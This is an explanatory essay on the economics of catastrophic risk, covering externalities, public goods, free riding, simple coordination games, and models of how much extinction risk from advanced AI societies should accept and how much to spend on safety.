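# Why societies run more catastrophic risk than their members want: externalities, collective action and races

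## Externalities, public goods and catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that kills or ruins a large share of a population, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. People disagree about how much of it to accept, since risky activities often bring benefits too. Economists worry that a society can end up with more of this risk than its own members want, even if all of them are sensible and well informed. This can happen because whoever decides about a risk usually bears only a small share of the possible harm, and whoever pays for protection usually gets only a small share of the benefit. Welfare economics and game theory provide the concepts for analyzing this problem precisely, many of which economists first worked out by studying factory smoke and lighthouses.

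In 2012, several research groups studying H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in humans, deliberately created strains that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident would start the pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) recounts that the US government suspended funding for this type of work and commissioned a study from the firm Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risks but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

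Suppose, for illustration, that the experiment is worth $1 million to the laboratory in grants and reputation, and carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm (the probability times the loss) is $10 million, ten times the gain. But the laboratory can lose no more than it owns, say $200 million, so its own expected loss is $2,000. The experiment therefore looks well worth doing to the laboratory, even if its staff are not reckless and do the arithmetic correctly.

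Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2007, when poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, in England, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the compulsory slaughter, farmers lost animals and trade, and shoppers paid more for food.

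### Externalities

Economists call a cost of this sort an externality, meaning an effect of one party's choice on others for which the chooser neither pays nor is paid. The classic account is Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which compared an investment's "private net product", or what the investor gets from it, with its "social net product", or what everyone gets. Where the two differ, self-interested investors invest too much or too little. For example, the owner of a factory in a residential street does not have to compensate the neighbours it harms, and the owner of a lighthouse cannot easily charge the ships it guides. Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders and subsidising those that help them. He gave as a partial example the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out.

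Pigou also thought scientific research was the most important of all the unpaid services, because inventors so rarely keep the gains. In the flu case, the public gets most of the knowledge as well as most of the danger, so the risk to outsiders does not by itself show that the world has too much virology. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that it does. They object that funders already credit wider benefits when they judge scientific merit, but have much cruder tools for counting risks to outsiders. They propose estimating the expected harm in money and adding it to the cost of the grant, so that reviewers can go on comparing projects as they do now.

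### Public goods and the size of the group

Economists now usually reserve the term public good for something that passes two tests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The first, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1954, is that one person can consume the good without leaving less for others. The second, which Richard Musgrave proposed a few years later, is that a supplier cannot keep anyone out. National defence is the standard example. A lower chance of a pandemic also passes both tests, because one household's safety does not reduce its neighbour's, and no company can sell that safety to one and withhold it from the other. This makes it attractive to free ride, which means leaving others to pay for a public good that one will enjoy anyway.

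Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free riding gets worse as groups grow, so that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), trace this claim to two causes. One person's shirking matters less in a large group, and if the members must divide the prize, each gets a smaller share. Olson allowed for "privileged" groups, in which one member has enough at stake to provide some of the good alone. A very large country might be in that position for some global risks.

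Olson's thesis is only partly right. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), showed that it depends on whether the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. In one of their examples, members of a university department must share all computer terminals. In a department of ten, a $500 terminal improves its buyer's own access by a tenth, so she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy one. In a department of a hundred the figure is $50,000, so a purchase is less likely, as Olson's thesis predicts. But when the cost is fixed, a larger group can be more likely to get the good. If a network connection has a fixed fee and one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay all of it, a site with 10 users has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, a site with 100 has about a 60 per cent chance, and a site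 with 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

Protection against catastrophe is often more like the network connection. A better air filter on the laboratory costs the same whether a thousand people live downwind or a billion. Extra neighbours do not weaken anyone's reason to pay for it, but they do raise its total value. The gap between what one person would buy and what all of them together would want therefore grows with the population, so this part of Olson's thesis still holds. Oliver and Marwell also allow that a good may be so expensive that no single member would ever pay for it. Then nobody provides it, whatever the group's size, unless the members find a way to pool their money.

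Group size also affects political influence. Esteban and Ray quote an example from the economist Vilfredo Pareto in which a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one man. He will fight hard for it, and they will barely resist. A firm that profits from a dangerous activity has the same advantage over the public that bears the danger. But this is only a tendency. In Esteban and Ray's own model of competing groups, the larger group is more likely to win whenever the burden of effort rises at least as fast as the square of effort, even if its members have to split the prize.

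### Three games

Game theorists study situations in which the result for each party depends on what the others do. Their basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Self-interested parties can settle into an equilibrium that all of them dislike. Economists compare such outcomes with those a social planner would choose. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets everyone's actions to maximise the welfare of a stated group. Using this benchmark does not commit anyone to central planning.

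Three small games recur in the study of shared risks. Suppose two neighbouring countries, North and South, could each gain protection worth 100 from a station that detects outbreaks early. In the tables, North's payoff comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one station covers both countries and costs 150. If both pay, they split the bill; if only one pays, it carries the whole cost. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers for two people and a radio station.)

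| Prisoner's dilemma | South pays | South does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| North pays | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| North does not pay | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Whatever South does, North does better by not paying. It gets 100 instead of 25 if South pays, and 0 instead of −50 if South does not. South faces the same payoffs, so neither pays, and both get 0 when they could have had 25. Exchanging promises would not help, since a country that trusts its neighbour's promise gains 75 by breaking its own. An enforceable contract would work if it set a fine of more than 75 for not paying, because each country would then do best to pay regardless of what it expected from the other.

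The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any one of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose that disease can enter through either country, so that each must run its own station at a cost of 75, and one station is useless without the other.

| Stag hunt | South pays | South does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| North pays | 25, 25 | −75, 0 |
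| North does not pay | 0, −75 | 0, 0 |

If South pays, North wants to pay too, and the same holds in reverse, so neither is tempted to cheat. But if South does not pay, North would lose 75 by paying, so "both pay" and "neither pays" are both equilibria. On these numbers, North should pay only if it thinks the chance that South will pay is above 75 per cent. Reassurance from a believable announcement or an inspection visit can be enough to move both countries to the equilibrium where both pay, and neither then has any reason to stop.

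Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a single station again protects both countries, but costs only 60.

| Chicken | South pays | South does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| North pays | 70, 70 | 40, 100 |
| North does not pay | 100, 40 | 0, 0 |

Each country would now build the station alone if it were sure that the other would not, but would much prefer the other to build it. In the two stable outcomes exactly one country pays, and the danger is that both hold out. In a third equilibrium the countries choose at random. Each pays with probability 4/7, so about 18 per cent of the time neither pays and there is no station. Reassurance does not help, because a country that feels sure its neighbour will pay stops paying. Promises to refuse can do damage, since each side gains by being the first to commit itself,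 and if both do so they get nothing. An agreement about whose turn it is to pay does help, because the country whose turn has come would lose the station if it backed out. An even split of the bill, by contrast, needs a binding contract, since either country could gain 30 by dropping out.

The remedy changes between the tables only because the cost of protection and the way it works change. The countries' characters stay the same.

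### Hazard rates and the value of a statistical life

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance of getting through *T* years without the catastrophe is *e*^(−*hT*), so a rate of 0.1 per cent a year leaves about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century. The same formula can convert a probability over a century into an annual rate. In a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of roughly 0.18 per cent a year. Ord's figure is one man's judgement, and the rate may not stay constant, but the annual form is easier to compare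 with other dangers.

The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the total people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together save one life on average. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Removing the risk would save one life on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure summarises how people trade money against small changes in their chance of dying. It does not put a price on any particular person or imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

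The same example shows why private purchases provide too little protection when the risk is shared. Suppose the danger is a single event that would kill all 10,000 people, still with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a $2 million precaution would remove it. Each person's risk is the same as before, so the precaution is worth $10 million to the group. But no individual who cares only about his own safety would spend more than $1,000 on it, so nobody will buy it unless they find some way to act together.

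### How catastrophes differ from pollution

Catastrophes add difficulties that factory smoke does not, and the first is that the harm may exceed anyone's wealth. Farquhar and colleagues note that many universities insure themselves and could not cover the damage from a disastrous accident (lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof"), and that the losses from a global pandemic would be too big even for a reinsurer, a company that insures insurance companies. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a much weaker deterrent, and in the worst cases there may be nobody left to sue or to compensate. Trial and error also fails for an event that would end the species, because there is no record of past cases to learn from and no second attempt after a mistake. By contrast, a town can watch its smoke and tighten the rules year by year, and insurers can use long records to price house fires, which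 strike about one house in 300 each year by Leigh's figure. For extinction risks, a society has to act on estimates, and if it charges for the risk, it has to do so before anything has gone wrong.

Economists came late to catastrophic risk. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* (2024), Stephen Davies calls a 2004 book on catastrophic-risk policy by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, the most prominent economic coverage of the subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is a global public good that markets are likely to undersupply. Leigh applied the same reasoning to engineered pandemics and advanced AI in his Australian Treasury lecture (the Giblin Lecture, May 2026). He argued that societies also underinvest because unborn people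 cannot take part in markets or elections, a problem separate from free riding among countries.

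## What it means for a society to run more risk than its members want

In the prisoner's dilemma about the outbreak station, neither North nor South regrets refusing to pay, so in one sense both countries run exactly the risk they want. A sceptic could say the same of any Nash equilibrium, on the grounds that people who wanted more safety would buy it.

But a country that takes its neighbour's conduct as given may choose differently for itself than it would for both countries. North would vote against paying alone but for a treaty that made both countries pay. The claim that a society runs more risk than its members want is about the vote on the treaty.

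### Three levels of risk

Equilibrium risk is the level of catastrophic risk that results when each party does what is best for itself. The living people's optimum is the level that a social planner who counts only people now alive would choose. If those people are identical, each of them would also choose this level for everyone at an equal share of the cost, so we can call it the level they "want". The all-generations optimum is the level that a planner who also counts people not yet born would choose. The risk gap is equilibrium risk minus one of these optima, and its size can depend heavily on which optimum is used.

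In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) draws the same distinction between a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people, and an "impersonal" one, which also includes every generation that might come to exist. The paper analyzes the person-affecting perspective and leaves the other for later. Leigh, in his Australian Treasury lecture, cites calculations in which heavy spending to reduce AI risk pays for itself even if future people count for nothing. Philosophers have not settled how much unborn people matter, but the main argument that societies run more risk than their members want does not depend on the answer.

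### Ten countries and one shared danger

Imagine *n* identical countries facing a single catastrophe in which each would lose *L*. Safety spending adds up across borders, and a total of *X* leaves a probability of catastrophe

*p*(*X*) = *p*₀ · *e*^(−*X*/*k*)

Here *p*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Every *k* dollars spent on safety cuts the remaining risk to about 37 per cent of what it was, so a higher *k* means safety is more expensive. Each country tries to minimise its own spending plus its own expected loss, *pL*.

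One more dollar lowers the risk by *p*/*k*, which saves the country that spends it *Lp*/*k*. The country keeps spending until this saving falls to a dollar, at *p* = *k*/*L*. A planner counts the savings of all *n* countries, *nLp*/*k*, so spends until *p* = *k*/(*nL*). Equilibrium risk is therefore *n* times the optimum for people now living.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the mechanism. There are ten countries, each would lose $100 trillion, *k* is $500 billion, and the risk without any spending is 2 per cent. In the bottom row, the planner counts the loss to people not yet born as nine times the loss to the living, an arbitrary choice.

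| | Total spending | Remaining risk | Cost to each country (spending plus expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | $693 billion | 0.5% | $569 billion |
| Living people's optimum | $1,844 billion | 0.05% | $234 billion |
| All-generations optimum | $2,996 billion | 0.005% | $305 billion |

In equilibrium, spending another $1 billion would cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. This would reduce the paying country's expected losses by $1 billion, which only matches what it spent, so it has no reason to spend more. It would also save the other nine countries $9 billion in total, which the paying country ignores.

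All ten countries would be $335 billion better off at the living people's optimum, but they would not stay there without enforcement. If nine countries each pay their $184 billion, the tenth can keep its own $184 billion by dropping out. The risk then rises only from 0.05 to 0.072 per cent, which costs the defector about $22 billion in expected losses. On these numbers, living people would be better off even at the all-generations optimum, which also counts the unborn, than in the equilibrium where countries free ride on each other.

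The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) gives a general version of this derivation for programmers and administrators who share responsibility for a computer system. It shows that when identical people's efforts add up, total effort in equilibrium stays the same however many people there are, while the optimal total rises with their number. With twenty countries of the same size instead of ten, equilibrium risk would still be 0.5 per cent, but the optimal risk would halve to 0.025 per cent. The lecture slides *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) reach the corresponding result for two households that both contribute to a public good. Together, the households value one more unit at twice its cost in equilibrium, but at exactly its cost at the efficient level.

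The direction of the gap is more general than the factor of *n*, which comes from the exponential curve. If risk fell in inverse proportion to spending, equilibrium risk would be √*n* times the optimum, or about three times with ten countries. The formula also assumes that each country finds the first dollar worth spending. If the same $1,000 trillion of possible losses were divided among forty or more equal countries, none would spend anything, and the risk would stay at 2 per cent.

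Countries can do better when their stakes are unequal. Varian finds that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort while everyone else free rides. If one country stood to lose $300 trillion of the $1,000 trillion, and no other had as much at stake, it would spend about $1,242 billion by itself and reduce the risk to 0.17 per cent. That risk is still more than three times the optimum, but much closer to it than the risk with ten equal countries.

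### Some risk is worth running

The planner in the example stops at a risk of 0.05 per cent because cutting it to 0.005 per cent would cost another $1,151 billion and save the living only $450 billion in expected losses. No finite sum would remove the risk entirely. A risk of 0.5 per cent does not prove that anything has gone wrong, because the planner would choose it too if safety were ten times as expensive, with *k* at $5 trillion. To show that a society runs more risk than its members want, one has to find a further precaution worth more to everyone together than it costs.

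Waiting can also be dangerous. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will probably die soon without it.

The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, which a safe superintelligent system would end. The risk from the system itself shrinks each year as safety research continues. Delay helps until the yearly reduction in the system's risk has fallen to the level of the background risk. If the system's risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of disaster from the system is about 1 per cent.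 The planner in this model maximises the chance that humanity fulfils its long-run potential, so the optimal level of risk can be above zero even when all generations count.

The best level of risk depends partly on people's attitude to risk. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a strongly risk-averse planner accepts only a tiny chance of extinction in return for much faster growth. Sometimes the best amount of a risky activity is none. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI when deployment exposes it to cyber losses. If each dollar the firm loses comes with *e* dollars of harm to others, a planner chooses as the firm would if its own losses were 1 + *e* times as large. The best level of deployment can then be zero even when the firm, left alone, would deploy.

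### The argument in general form

The reasoning does not depend on countries or on dollars. It needs four premises:

1. Each party that decides about the risk bears a smaller share of the harm than of the gain from running it.
2. Each party can change the risk by its own choices.
3. No contract, tax or law makes up the difference.
4. Each party responds to the costs and benefits that fall on itself.

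If all of these hold, each party stops taking precautions even though more would still benefit the group on balance. This can happen even when nobody misjudges the danger, which is a separate cause of excessive risk. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, argues that AI firms could keep racing towards superintelligence even if everyone involved saw that it threatened extinction and would give up a good deal of wealth to reduce the danger.

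The first premise must compare the decision-maker's share of the harm with its share of the gain, because a laboratory that received a tenth of the benefits of its research and a tenth of the harm would make the same choices as a planner. A country that refuses to pay for safety easily meets the condition that its share of the harm is smaller, since it keeps all the money it saves and bears only part of the extra risk.

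The second premise is more questionable than it looks. In the stag hunt, neither country could lower the risk alone. Varian shows that when protection is only as strong as its weakest part, identical parties can, without outside help, reach the level of protection a planner would choose.

### When the chooser would die too

An obvious objection to the first premise is that someone who would die in the catastrophe has a strong reason to prevent it. A reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* raised this in the comments. The reader accepted that an AI researcher might achieve little by resigning, since the firm would replace him. But a chief executive directs the firm's resources, and the reader asked why he would carry on if he values his survival and thinks superintelligence is near and bad.

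But his life is only one of about 8 billion. If he values his own safety at the rate used earlier, $10 million per statistical life, he would accept a 1 per cent chance of death for a little over $100,000. If that 1 per cent is a chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 80 million lives. If he values his life a hundred times as highly, he would want about $10 million to accept the risk, which a successful founder might make many times over. He would still be leaving the other 80 million expected deaths out of his calculation.

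Hardly anyone would take a 50 per cent chance of death for money, so the commenter has a point that an executive would hold back if he expected disaster and his decision would settle whether it happened. But there is still a wide range of risks that one person might sensibly take for himself and that would be terrible for everyone together.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same comparison for two rival AI developers. A developer that fully counts its own ruin waits until the expected prize covers its costs plus its own expected loss, but the planner waits until the expected prize covers those costs plus both rivals' expected losses. Suppose deployment has a 90 per cent chance of success, each rival loses 100 if it fails, and development costs almost nothing. The developer then goes ahead once the prize is worth about 11, but the planner waits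 until it is worth about 22. Tan concludes that voluntary caution is not enough to close the gap. Tan's planner counts only the two rivals' losses, and including bystanders' losses would widen the gap.

Concern for one's own survival can even favour haste. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a government that fears a nuclear attack gains more from launching AGI early than humanity as a whole does. If the government faces an annual danger of 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, its best time to launch is when the chance of an AGI disaster is still about 9 per cent.

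### Contracts and a single world government

According to the Coase theorem, bargaining will remove an externality without help from the state if property rights are clear and negotiation costs little. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery that placates its neighbours with free bread. If the bakery's smoke covers a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but the city government can regulate the smoke. Controlling harm to the whole world requires an agreement among states, which have no government above them.

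In the ten-country example, a suitable agreement would have the other nine countries refund 90 cents of every dollar that a country spends on safety. A dollar of safety then costs that country 10 cents, and it keeps spending until the risk reaches 0.05 per cent. Varian's remedy is a fine equal to the harm done to others, which each country would owe if the catastrophe happened. Here the fine would be $900 trillion, owed by a country that had just lost $100 trillion. An agreement therefore has to take effect before the catastrophe, and somebody has to make the members keep to it.

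Even a single world government could run more risk than its members want. If it gave every living person equal weight, it would be the model's planner, and free riding between countries would disappear. But its officials would still bear only a small part of the harm. Leigh points out that politicians gain little from prevention, because its successes are disasters that never happen, and that a single voter gains almost nothing from studying a danger he can hardly affect. The economist's essay contrasts politicians with a homeowner who knows the roof will fail in ten years. The homeowner has a reason to repair it even if he plans to sell this year, because a sound roof raises the price of the house, whereas a politician who leaves office has nothing comparable to sell.

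World government might also create new dangers. Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the possible harms of the machinery needed to enforce a pause in AI development. A government that answered only to living people would have no reason to reduce risk below the level that was best for them, except to the extent that they cared about their descendants.

### Altruistic actors

Altruism weakens the fourth premise. In the model, if each country counts the others' losses at a fraction *a* of its own, it behaves as if it stood to lose *L*(1 + *a*(*n* − 1)). With ten countries and *a* at one tenth, equilibrium risk drops from 0.5 to 0.26 per cent, which is still about five times the optimum. Risk falls to the optimum only if each country cares about the others as much as about itself.

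But even weak altruism limits the gap. However many parties there are, equilibrium risk in this model never exceeds 1/*a* times the optimum. If billions of people each gave a stranger's life a thousandth of the weight of their own, the ratio could approach a thousand but not billions.

Altruists can also free ride on each other. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, modelled people who care about the total amount of a public good but not who pays for it. As the economy grows, the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero. Andreoni took this as a sign that the theory was wrong, since it doesn't match even the broadest facts about charity. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, proposed that people also get satisfaction from giving itself, often called a warm glow. This makes the predictions far more realistic. But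 the satisfaction doesn't depend on how much risk remains, so there is no particular reason for donations to add up to what a planner would spend.

### People who want different levels of risk

Identical countries agree on the best common level of risk, but real people may disagree about it, for instance because the rich will generally pay more than the poor for the same reduction in danger.

Suppose that five of the ten countries would lose $150 trillion each and the other five $50 trillion each. In equilibrium the high-stakes countries pay for all of the risk reduction, and the risk is 0.33 per cent. The planner still wants 0.05 per cent. But if all ten countries split the planner's bill equally, each low-stakes country would vote against the plan, because its total cost would be $209 billion, compared with $167 billion in equilibrium, where it contributes nothing.

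If each country instead pays in proportion to what it could lose, the total cost falls to $117 billion for each low-stakes country. For each high-stakes country, it falls from $679 billion (if the five divide the equilibrium bill evenly) to $352 billion. All ten would then choose exactly 0.05 per cent. This suggests a cautious definition for cases where people differ, in which a society runs more risk than its members want if they would all prefer some lower level of risk under some division of the bill.

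Disagreements between young and old are harder to settle with money. Take a technology that would give everyone twenty more years of life if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. Someone who expects to live another sixty years gains on average as long as the chance of failure is below 25 per cent. Someone with ten years left gains on average as long as it is below 67 per cent. If the chance of failure is 40 per cent, the young person should want the technology stopped and the old person should want it launched. It is hard to see what payment would persuade either of them to accept the other's choice.

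Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence. Other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than the young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He allows for exceptions, such as a grandparent who would accept a delay for a grandchild's sake. He also finds that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off would probably launch sooner. The optimum for people now alive therefore depends on how the planner weighs one person's years against another's, and economics alone cannot determine those weights.

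The old person and the young person disagree about launching at today's odds, but both would vote to wait a year if further testing in that time would cut the chance of failure from 40 to 20 per cent. If we ignore the small chance of dying during that year, waiting raises the old person's expected remaining life from 18 years with an immediate launch to about 24, and the young person's from 48 years to about 64.

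## How much risk people would choose if one decision bound everyone

Measuring a risk gap requires estimates of both the optimal risk and the risk people actually run. Most recent estimates of the optimum concern advanced AI, where the possible gains and losses are both extreme. They all assume a single decision-maker, which deliberately excludes free riding and racing. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model*, an online commentary on one of these models, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if!" The assumption is doubtful as a forecast but right for estimating the risk people would choose if one decision bound everyone.

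### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI could raise the growth of consumption from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, but that each year of using it this way carries a fixed chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run the AI. Another year raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g*, here 10 per cent, and exposes everyone to a probability *δ* of losing the rest of their lives. The best policy is to continue until

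*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the level *c*. A VSL of about $10 million makes a year of an American's life worth around $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6.

If the AI carries a 2 per cent risk per year, *g*/*δ* is 5. The value of life, *v*, is already higher than that, so society should not run the AI at all. If the risk is 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

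How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and is often described by a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

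Jones also models a single gamble, in which adopting AI either kills everyone at once or puts society permanently on a better path. The cut-off is the highest chance of extinction at which adopting AI is still better than never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. For the outcome in which everyone survives AI, Jones considers cases where consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and where average lifespans stay the same or double.

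| Curvature of utility (*γ*) | 10% growth, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite consumption, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The second row shows why even infinite riches may justify so little risk. If we set the well-being of the dead at 0 and that of an average American today at 6, then when *γ* is 2, well-being can't rise above 7, however rich people become. Going from 6 to 7 would be worth a 1-in-7 chance of death if the alternative were to stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would slowly bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the cut-off to about 7 per cent.

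The cut-off therefore depends heavily on *γ*. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing because a planner with it would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes 1.5 as a central estimate of *γ* from macroeconomics. At that value, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 10 per cent if growth is 10 per cent and lifespans don't change.

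Poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Suppose *γ* is 2, and the AI would make consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 2 per cent risk per year. The average American would not want to run it at all, but someone with half as much to spend would want to run it for more than five years and would accept a total risk of about 10 per cent.

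### Longer lives

The cut-offs in the last two columns of the table are much higher because the ceiling on well-being does not limit the value of extra years of life. People who would gain little from a tenfold rise in income may still want to live twice as long. When *γ* is 2 and growth is 10 per cent, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 5 to 29 per cent.

Bostrom assumes a much larger medical gain. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, because ageing itself proved hard to treat, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

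Much of the difference between Jones's figures and Bostrom's comes from how much medical progress they expect and how much they discount future years. If we put Bostrom's lifespans into Jones's formula, with *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk is about 72 per cent at an annual discount rate of 1 per cent, and 50 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. These are still very high risks. Anyone who thinks AI could soon defeat ageing has a serious, purely selfish reason to accept dangers that it would otherwise seem mad to accept.

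There are reasons for doubt apart from the medicine. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He allows for this by giving later years somewhat less weight, which lengthens the best delay without changing the general picture. An average also ignores who gets the years. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. By the 97 per cent calculation, a launch that was certain to kill almost 97 people in every 100 would then be acceptable, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years. Jones's planner likewise treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says many people would see the two differently and might want lower cut-offs.

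But the main problem with using 97 per cent as a benchmark is that it compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes the technology safer, people can do better than either. Bostrom derives the best delay for this case, and his solution implies launching once the chance of disaster has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5 per cent), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07 per cent), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that takes about nine years. Discounting future life at 3 per cent a year lowers that threshold to about 15 per cent.

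A developer who launched immediately at 50 per cent risk would therefore run 31 percentage points more risk than the optimum for people now living, even though 50 per cent is far below the break-even risk. A high tolerance for danger raises the optimum but does not eliminate the gap.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their work. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

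This plan assumes that someone controls the timing, and nobody does. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. Longer pauses would require governments to act, and he lists many ways such pauses could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Computing hardware could also keep improving during the pause, making later progress more sudden and more dangerous.

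### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and asks what share of national income people should spend on making it safer. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But no one is selling complete safety at that price, so the answer also depends on what the money can achieve. The best share of income, *s*, satisfies

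*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *η* is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 gives a *V* of about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and a deliberately low *η* of 0.01, people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP, largely because people limited their activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those exposed to it. Earlier, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had assumed a somewhat higher death rate and estimated that society would pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

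The comparison shows that people will give up a lot of income to stay alive. It is weaker evidence about whether they will pay for a public good, because someone who stayed at home in 2020 also reduced his own chance of infection.

The full model's baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Half of this risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy for people who care only about themselves is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, or to 5.9 per cent if money could remove at most a fifth of the risk.

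Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mainly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, for example, assuming an initial risk of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent reduces the best share to zero.

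The weakest input is the estimate of how effective the spending would be. The baseline share would come to more than $4 trillion a year in the United States alone, and no one has done safety research on anything like that scale. The claim that spending at least 1 per cent is usually worthwhile is easier to believe than the larger figures, but it also rests on guesses about what the money would achieve.

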